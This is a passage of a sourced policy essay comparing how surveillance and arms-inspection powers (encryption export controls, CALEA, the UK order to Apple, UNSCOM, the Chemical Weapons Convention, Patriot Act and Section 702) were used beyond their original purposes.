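The plan predated the Clinton administration. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved a strategy to seek a law keeping digital telephone networks open to wiretaps, then turn to encryption about a year later. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that success with telephones would provide "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony* (2005) reproduces a related top-secret memo, which the government declassified only in 1996. Congress had passed the telephone law in 1994, when the public could not have known that officials saw it as a first step.

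These papers show that agencies wanted a domestic mandate, but not that anyone set the 40-bit limit to weaken American products. There is less evidence for that. In written testimony to the committee in 1995, the FBI said the controls had quite possibly reduced how many encryption products Americans bought and how fast those products spread. The bureau therefore knew about the domestic effect and had reason to welcome it.

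Officials then openly used the export rule to pursue the domestic aim. In August 1995 the administration offered easier export of 64-bit software if the keys were "properly escrowed", meaning that approved agents held copies. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls and let firms export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which also gave police access. Firms could now win permission to sell abroad by agreeing to build products that the FBI could tap at home. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, urged Congress to consider requiring such access domestically. A House committee approved a bill to do so, but it never became law.

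### The government's case

The government had good arguments for the controls. Wiretaps help convict kidnappers, drug traffickers and terrorists, and a judge has to authorise them. The agencies were trying to preserve this existing power. If every phone encrypted its calls, wiretap orders would become useless even though no legislature had decided to abolish wiretapping.

The National Research Council found that the export controls had some effect in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, because over half of all information-technology sales came from the United States and very few foreign companies built good encryption into everyday software. Much of the traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose this advantage but wanted to delay the loss. The rules also made exceptions where weak encryption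 would do the most harm, so banks could use strong encryption for money transfers.

Some decisions that looked absurd made more sense from the NSA's point of view. In 1993 federal investigators opened a criminal case against Philip Zimmermann, whose free e-mail encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet. They closed it in 1996 without charges. The committee explained that two copies of such a program overseas were no threat to national security but 20 million might be. The State Department also allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the same code. An adversary working from the book would have to type in the code by hand and could make mistakes. Even so, the committee wrote that the controls, pushed to such an extreme, appeared "manifestly ridiculous".

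The study also noted that encryption was not widely used in the United States either, so lack of interest may explain much of the limited use abroad that officials credited to the controls. Major powers used their own ciphers, which the controls could not restrict. The study recommended gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and it opposed any law against using encryption within the United States.

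### How the controls receded

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it at open meetings. In 1995 he sued, arguing that requiring a licence first was a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. She later struck down the licensing rules as they applied to him. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and judges could not properly review their decisions.

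The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the hearing, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. *Bernstein v. United States* added to the pressure on the government without settling the law. How far the First Amendment limits licences for software is still in dispute. When the government restricted AI models in 2026, an American official cited the encryption controls as a precedent.

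Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much. An industry survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Many of the foreign ones were poor. The committee read their brochures and manuals and found a British product that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. But customers were beginning to see American products as the weak ones, and RSA Data Security, a leading American firm, had announced a partnership with Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a safe minimum.

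As internet commerce grew, members of Congress from both parties backed bills to lift the controls. In January 2000 the Clinton administration issued rules that let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length after a one-time technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The government relaxed the controls because a large industry opposed them, not because a court or a sunset clause required it to. Most people subject to a control regime don't have an ally like that.

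### The weaknesses found in 2015

Programmers had built support for export-grade keys into the software that secures web connections, and much of it stayed there after 2000 so that old programs would still work. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this leftover support. Browsers and websites agree on a kind of encryption when they first connect, and an attacker between them could change the browser's request to specify the old export grade. Many websites still responded with a 512-bit key, and a bug made several major browsers accept it. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power, then read and alter the traffic. Many sites kept the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many visitors. The NSA's public website was among those at risk.

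Two months later researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys. The flaw lay in the connection protocol, so even a browser without bugs could be attacked. About 8 per cent of the million most popular secure websites were vulnerable, and most of those relied on the same few 512-bit numbers. An attacker could spend a week of heavy computing on one of those numbers and then break each connection in about a minute.

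There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack before software firms issued fixes. The engineers who left the old options in place for fifteen years share the blame. But the options existed only because of the export rule, and in 2015 they also exposed Americans, whose encryption the rule was never meant to restrict.

### Wiretap access in the phone network

The telephone law that Scowcroft had wanted first became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994. It requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and hand them over when police have a court order. The FBI argued that digital switching was making wiretaps impossible. But the bureau pressed on with its 1992 proposal even though its field offices had reported no cases in which new technology had hampered a wiretap,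 according to documents described in *New Docs Reveal NSA Involvement in Digital Telephony Proposal* (1993). Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, had obtained the documents. The FBI may still have been right about the future, since mobile and digital services were growing fast.

Congress limited the law in several ways. The government may not dictate the design of equipment, and a phone company employee has to activate each wiretap inside the company's switches. A company does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Congress also exempted "information services", which at the time included the internet.

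That last limit held for about a decade. In 2004 the Justice Department and the FBI asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the law. In 2005 the FCC applied it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, relying on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. Universities and civil-liberties groups sued, and an appeals court upheld the extension in 2006 by two votes to one. The law's purpose had not drifted much, since officials extended it publicly and with court review, and police still needed a court order for each wiretap. However, a regulator had made a change that Congress had declined to make in 1994.

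The most serious known misuse of the wiretap systems came from outside the government. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had spent months inside the networks of at least nine US telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records in bulk and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests, which Beijing could use to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

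Salt Typhoon seems to have got in mainly through ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched routers, so CALEA probably did not give the intruders their way in, although it did ensure that there was something valuable to reach once inside. An earlier case in Greece shows the danger of built-in access more directly. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders activated the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

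After Salt Typhoon, the US cybersecurity agency advised officials who were likely targets to use end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required phone companies to secure their whole networks against intruders. It withdrew that ruling in November, under a new chairman, but the companies still had to provide wiretap access.

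### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the home secretary give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to keep or build the ability to comply with warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and police or intelligence agencies still need a warrant to read anyone's data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, companies that receive a notice are under gagging orders.

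In January 2025 the Home Office served such a notice on Apple concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even with a warrant. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* mentions a court filing that described the order as covering iCloud customers worldwide. Computer Weekly also noted that the filing rested on "assumed facts", so the filing does not prove what the secret order contained.

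In February Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* observed that this seems to have amounted to compliance, because Apple can read British backups that lack the extra protection. American software firms in the 1990s had often given everyone the weak version, but Apple could switch off one feature in one country, so mainly British customers lost protection.

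Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The British government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The US government also objected to the order, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October the *Financial Times* had reported a new order, which EFF described as allegedly limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

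The secrecy hampered elected politicians as well as the public. In their judgment of 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quoted a letter from two members of the US Congress. The members wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government's lawyer had argued that confirming it would help hostile actors. But the tribunal found that confirmation would do little or no damage because so much was already public, The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reported. Some of the press reports appeared to come from private briefings by the government's own officials.

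In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a home or a car. The spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". But a search warrant affects one suspect's home, whereas this notice removed a protection from every British customer, and for almost two years the government would not admit to voters that it existed. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful or how much of its content the public may see. It expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027.

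## Weapons inspections in Iraq and under the chemical weapons treaty

Arms inspectors need to enter closed sites, and the state that lets them in may suspect them of spying. In Iraq in the 1990s, that suspicion was partly right. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took much more care to prevent spying, and the United States later added its own limits, which critics think went too far.

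### How UNSCOM worked

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the declarations and supervise the destruction of the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. Until Iraq complied, other countries could not buy its oil. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time, and the Council expected them to finish in about six months.

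UNSCOM owned very little. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and accountants. France gave protective suits, Britain gave computers, and Germany gave helicopters. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, which cost it about $7 million a year. UNSCOM's own annual cash budget was only about $31 million.

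Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, was on loan from the State Department. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he defended using people from national security agencies on the grounds that hardly anyone else employs experts on ballistic missiles. The inspectors signed contracts that forbade them to take instructions from governments or pass on information without permission. Asked how much information reached their governments anyway, Duelfer answered, "Frankly, a lot." Some sharing was unavoidable, because UNSCOM couldn't have Russian engineers assess an Iraqi missile engine without showing it to them. But UNSCOM couldn't control what a government did with the knowledge afterwards.

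### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM concluded that the security units hiding material from its inspectors also protected Saddam. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan, and from 1996 inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. According to a *Washington Post* report that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, Ekeus said he warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

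In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, officially because Iraqi guards might catch an inspector wearing the equipment. American agents who entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff installed hidden receivers that automatically sent the signals to the NSA in Maryland. The NSA let only Duelfer and the new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, see the results. It passed on what it considered relevant to banned weapons, and Washington kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA's were partial. UNSCOM had no independent way to find out what was missing, although American officials once let its staff visit NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material.

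Ritter resigned in August 1998. In Lynch (1999), *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, he said that the Americans had "bullied their way in" and were giving none of the information back. Butler called it "completely false" that he had let them run such an operation inside UNSCOM. American officials said they had stopped sharing the information only with Ritter, whom the Justice Department was investigating over claims that he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Because Ritter had lost his access, he was in a poor position to know what Butler received.

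American officials at first denied the interception, but in January 1999 they confirmed it and admitted that the United States had kept some of the material. They argued that they had been helping UNSCOM and that anything else they overheard was a bonus. In TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), one intelligence official asked, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?"

A second operation was harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons plants and laboratories across Iraq, and from March 1996 relay stations sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links. Those links carried military traffic generally unrelated to banned weapons. American officials told him they had considered the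 risk of discrediting arms control and judged discovery unlikely. His sources also said that the CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but kept it from Ekeus and Butler.

The evidence for this operation is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

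In the first operation, the United States kept recordings made for the inspectors and could reuse them against Saddam. UNSCOM's leaders at least knew about the recording. If Gellman's sources were right, the second operation served American military intelligence from the start and used UNSCOM as cover.

Nobody has shown that the intercepts guided Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. But the bombs hit the headquarters of the security organisation that UNSCOM had been tracking, and the home of the man who ran the concealment and Saddam's personal protection. American officials conceded to TIME that the receivers had picked up details of possible targets but said they had helped "only moderately".

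### What the inspectors found and what the spying cost

UNSCOM destroyed chemical weapons at Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons site, using an incinerator and a treatment plant that it had Iraqi workers build. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. Records from suppliers and from Iraq itself showed that the country had bought tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria and hospitals buy by the kilogram. Iraqi officials blamed the purchases on ignorant clerks. In July 1995 they admitted to an offensive programme, and after Kamal's defection they admitted filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They had also denied making VX, a highly toxic nerve agent, but eventually declared 3.9 tons of it.

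In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the nuclear agency, so the panel was partly judging its own members' work. But evidence from after the 2003 invasion supported its conclusion. American investigators, by then led by Duelfer, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

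The eavesdropping contributed little to these results. Iraq had admitted to the biological programme before any inspector carried a scanner. Decoding took so long that the intercepts never led a team to hidden material in time, although they helped UNSCOM understand how the concealment worked. The British analysts were tired of listening to thousands of hours of tape, 99 per cent of it useless according to TIME. UNSCOM could not have worked without help from governments, but it probably didn't need the eavesdropping.

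The spying reports did not end the inspections. Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring in October, and UNSCOM left just before the December bombing. Duelfer mainly blamed divisions in the Security Council, where France and Russia were impatient to resume business with Iraq. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) says some officials feared that other UN disarmament work would suffer too. Buchanan thought that critics made too much of the spying, and that it unfairly discredited thousands of people who had done dangerous work honestly.

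The spying also made Iraq's behaviour harder to interpret. Even a government with no weapons left would have good reason to keep out people who were recording its president's bodyguards, so turning inspectors away was weaker evidence that it had weapons to hide. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years, during which American and British leaders came to believe, wrongly, that Iraq still had an arsenal.

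### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* says that Iraqi oil revenue paid for its work and that its staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or receive instructions from any government. A British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to inform Britain which Britons it planned to hire (Hansard, 2002). Blix accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that they get nothing in return.

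The new rules had drawbacks. The Washington Institute, an American research group, reported that some members of the Security Council wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms-control specialists out of UNMOVIC. Duelfer told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that borrowed staff were easier to discipline. He could send one home within two days by telephoning their government, whereas the UN's rules made it very difficult to dismiss an employee. He had good reason to worry, since Kamal had revealed that Iraq was paying one of UNSCOM's translators, and Duelfer later confirmed that Iraq had paid someone else on the UN payroll. Inspectors employed directly by the UN depend less on their home governments, but the inspected country can still bribe them.

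UNMOVIC inspected sites in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion in March 2003. It found no active programme to make banned weapons, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Its cautious reports proved more accurate than the claims of American and British intelligence. However, four months is a short period on which to judge the inspections, and they did not prevent the invasion.

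New employment contracts would not have kept hidden antennas out of equipment that a government built and maintained. UNSCOM lost control of the first operation when the NSA took the raw recordings, even though UNSCOM's chairman still received a share. To prevent both problems, an inspectorate has to hold its own data and be able to take its equipment apart. So would an inspectorate that used computer chips to verify an AI agreement between countries.

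### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Countries join it voluntarily, and 193 have done so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs its own inspectors, who watch countries destroy their declared weapons and visit factories that handle dual-use chemicals. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

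Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their formulas, and armies feared that they would learn military secrets. The treaty deals with this through managed access, which lets the host shield what is unrelated to chemical weapons. Its staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or limit tests to checking for particular weapons chemicals. Such a test can show that a vat at a drug factory contains no nerve agent without revealing what it does contain. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is legal.

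The OPCW also classifies sensitive reports, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A country can reject particular inspectors, but only before an inspection is announced. When inspectors arrive, the country can examine their equipment to confirm that it is of an approved type. A similar check might have exposed the antennas in Iraq.

The strongest power in the treaty is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The procedure is much slower than UNSCOM's:

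1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
2. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. Until they arrive, it has to keep a record of vehicles leaving.
3. It must let them inside within 108 hours of landing.

With the minimum notice, the host can therefore have five days (12 + 108 hours). In 1996, UNSCOM agreed to wait for a senior official at sites that Iraq called sensitive, and in Baghdad the wait was about an hour and a half. A government could easily burn documents in five days, but chemical traces are harder to remove. UNSCOM found remnants of VX where Iraq said it had dumped the agent, but could not tell how much had been there.

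No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even after UN and OPCW investigators blamed Syria, a member since 2013, for a sarin attack in 2017. Governments fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused country would demand one in return. The OPCW has had no spying scandal like UNSCOM's, partly because no country has used its most intrusive power.

The OPCW also came under pressure, even though it had its own staff. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful.

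### The limits Congress added

Congress wrote the treaty into American law in 1998 and added several protections. If a company refuses entry, officials must get a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence specific to that site.

An FBI agent must accompany the foreign inspectors. The law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from going along, so regulators cannot use a weapons inspection to look for pollution or unsafe machinery. The ban also keeps out officials who might have noticed a real hazard.

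Two other provisions drew more criticism. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and samples taken in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories. Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, was among those who warned that other countries would copy these exemptions. The OPCW normally sends a sample to more than one laboratory, so that no single government controls the result. If every country kept its samples at home, a country violating the treaty could have its own chemists analyze them.

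The warrants are easier to defend than the presidential veto, because the treaty lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches but makes no such allowance for a veto. The harm from the veto is still hypothetical, since no one has asked for a challenge inspection in the United States, but the veto weakens any American complaint about another country that refuses one.

### Bond v. United States

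The treaty also requires its members to make chemical weapons a crime, and the 1998 law did so very broadly. The law defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless the person who has it intends a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine. The treaty takes this approach because a fixed list would have missed poisons that nobody had invented yet. But it also makes almost any harmful household product a chemical weapon if someone plans to hurt a person with it.

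In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her best friend pregnant. She stole one chemical from her employer, bought another online and spread them on the friend's doorknob, car door and mailbox. She tried 24 times over several months, according to the Washington Post, and the friend suffered only a minor burn. Local prosecutors did not take up the case. Federal postal inspectors set up cameras and identified Bond, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She received a six-year sentence.

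In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a conviction under the federal chemical weapons law could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the Constitution leaves most local crime to the states, so courts should not assume that Congress meant to take it over unless the law clearly indicates this. He found no clear indication that this law, which implements a treaty on chemical warfare, was meant to cover "a purely local crime". ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his objection that the government's reading would cover "everything from the detergent under the kitchen sink to the stain remover".

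Justice Antonin Scalia thought the words plainly did cover Bond. DRI's *The curious case of a jilted wife's chemical weapon* (2014) recounts that he accused the majority of "result-driven antitextualism" and would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to Bond. He had a point about the text, and the majority's approach left unclear what separates a local poisoning from a chemical attack. But it also let the Court avoid deciding how far Congress can use a treaty to expand its powers.

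The prosecution of Bond was a milder case of drift than the spying in Iraq. She had seriously tried to hurt someone, and the federal charge filled a gap local prosecutors had left. The government also acted in open court, where she could challenge it, although the challenge took seven years. The 1998 law set detailed limits on foreign inspectors, whom chemical companies worried about, but it limited American prosecutors mainly by requiring them to prove a harmful purpose.

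## Counter-terrorism surveillance in the United States and Britain

Surveillance laws, like the chemical weapons law used against Carol Anne Bond, are often broad because legislators cannot know what the next plot will look like. Official figures and court rulings let us compare the purpose of three American surveillance powers and one British one with how officials used them.

### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

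Police who search an American home with a warrant normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets a judge delay that notice. Agents can search the home while the occupant is out, and the occupant may not find out for a month or more. They can also seize property if the judge finds it reasonably necessary. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) adds that police often make such a seizure look like a burglary, perhaps by a rival drug gang, and that the target may then take revenge on the wrong people.

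In the year to September 2013, federal judges reported 11,129 requests for delayed notice, 6,480 for new warrants and 4,649 for longer delays. Judges refused 11 requests in all. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, drug offences accounted for 9,401 requests, or 84 per cent, and terrorism for 51, or just under 0.5 per cent. Drug investigators often ask for extensions, which raises their share, but drug offences still accounted for 80 per cent of requests for new warrants, against 0.6 per cent for terrorism.

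U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests for new warrants in fiscal 2023, more than two and a half times as many as ten years earlier, and 72 per cent of the warrants cited drugs. Critics say that Congress granted this power to fight terrorism and that police have used it for other purposes. Truthout's *Peekaboo, I See You* contrasts the 2013 total with the 47 delayed-notice searches that agents made between September 2001 and April 2003.

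The wording of the law weakens this criticism. US Code's *Additional grounds for issuing warrant* (2020) lets a judge delay notice of a search for evidence of any federal crime. Even the Patriot Act's full title included the aim "to enhance law enforcement investigatory tools". The Justice Department said that the section merely codified what courts already allowed, and some courts had approved secret searches in drug cases since the 1980s. Witmer-Rich replies that the courts had applied at least two standards and that Congress chose the looser one. One federal appeals court had normally required notice within seven days, while the 2001 Act required it only within "a reasonable period". In 2006 Congress set a normal limit of 30 days and required judges to report each request, but judges can still allow longer delays.

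The growth is also hard to interpret. Witmer-Rich argues that the totals probably mix secret entries into homes with GPS tracking, phone-location tracking and the collection of e-mails. A change in the paperwork for phone tracking could therefore raise the count even if agents entered no more homes. Congress ordered the count to monitor secret entries, but the published figures do not show how many there were.

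Congress openly authorised these searches for ordinary crime, so using them against drug dealers did not extend the power beyond its original scope. But supporters had presented the Act mainly as an emergency response to terrorism, and it passed with little debate. The search power might have met strong opposition as a separate bill.

### The phone-records programme

Section 215 of the same Act let the FBI seek an order for "any tangible things", such as a hotel's guest records, in an investigation into terrorism or spying. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In 2006 Congress tried to tighten the section by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

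By then the NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for more than four years on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the programme under the newly tightened section. It argued that the FBI had open investigations into al-Qaeda and similar groups, and that some of the country's phone records would reveal contacts between their members. Nobody could know which records until an analyst had a suspect's number and traced its past calls, so the government argued that the analyst needed all the records and that all of them were therefore relevant.

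The court agreed and ordered major phone companies to hand over daily records of the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls, but not their content. On this reasoning, almost any large set of data is relevant to an investigation if a computer might find a suspect in it. No judge of the court explained in writing why "relevant" could be read so broadly until August 2013, after the programme had become public. The orders aimed to cover nearly all calls, but the NSA had trouble processing mobile records, and officials told reporters in 2014 that it was collecting less than a third.

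The court restricted how the NSA used the records. An analyst could start a search only from a number reasonably suspected of being linked to a terrorist group, and in 2012 the agency used fewer than 300 such numbers. But the analyst could then follow contacts for three steps. If each number had been in contact with 75 new ones, a single search would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000, numbers at the third step.

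The NSA broke the rules. In 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been automatically comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For about six months the agency needed the court's permission for each search. The judges could discipline the NSA, but they depended on the government to report its own violations, which the public knew nothing about.

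In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, then investigated and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group. The board thought the FBI could well have found him without it.

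Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. They pointed out that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the section let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The other two members thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. They also valued the programme because, after an attack abroad, officials could use it to check quickly whether the attackers had contacts in the United States. The majority accepted that such reassurance had some value but did not think it justified collecting everyone's records.

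In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section expired on 1 June under its sunset clause, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could still request the records of a suspect's number and its contacts. That smaller system cost about $100 million over four years and, by the board's later count, produced only two reports with information the FBI did not already have. The NSA also found that it was receiving records it had no right to. It shut the system down in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

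### How Americans' messages enter the Section 702 database

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) deliberately excluded foreigners abroad. But by 2008, many foreign terrorists were using internet services based in the United States, where the Act's rules on wiretaps applied (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). Congress therefore added Section 702, which lets the government compel American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

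ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the steps:

1. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want. The surveillance court reviews the certificates and the rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. One certificate covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Others cover terrorism, foreign governments and, since 2025, drugs.
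2. The NSA or the FBI picks a target, who must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to have such intelligence. It then identifies the target's phone numbers or e-mail addresses.
3. The American company hands over the communications of those accounts, and the agencies store them.
4. Analysts search the stored messages. They may search for an American's name or e-mail address if they have a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence.

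An American's messages enter the database when that person is in touch with a target. In 2009, for example, the NSA was watching an al-Qaeda e-mail address in Pakistan when a message arrived from Najibullah Zazi, a legal resident of Colorado, asking for urgent help with an explosives recipe. The FBI stopped him before he could bomb the New York subway. But messages from an American journalist or relative who writes to a target enter the same database.

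The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. ODNI's total does not separate weapons dealers from diplomats or drug traffickers. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of targets (roughly 10,600 in 2025), those relevant to its full national-security investigations.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and for years its agents could search the data for evidence of ordinary crimes. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, the bureau also made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. Agents looked for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". In one case an analyst searched for 19,000 donors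 to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to be lawful.

This is a clear case of reuse. The government had collected the messages without individual warrants because its targets were foreigners abroad, and the FBI then used the messages to investigate people in the United States. But the known violations do not show a plan to persecute one political side, since agents searched for information on both left-wing protesters and supporters of President Trump. The FBI blamed confusion about the rules, and its software had made mistakes more likely by including Section 702 data in searches unless agents opted out.

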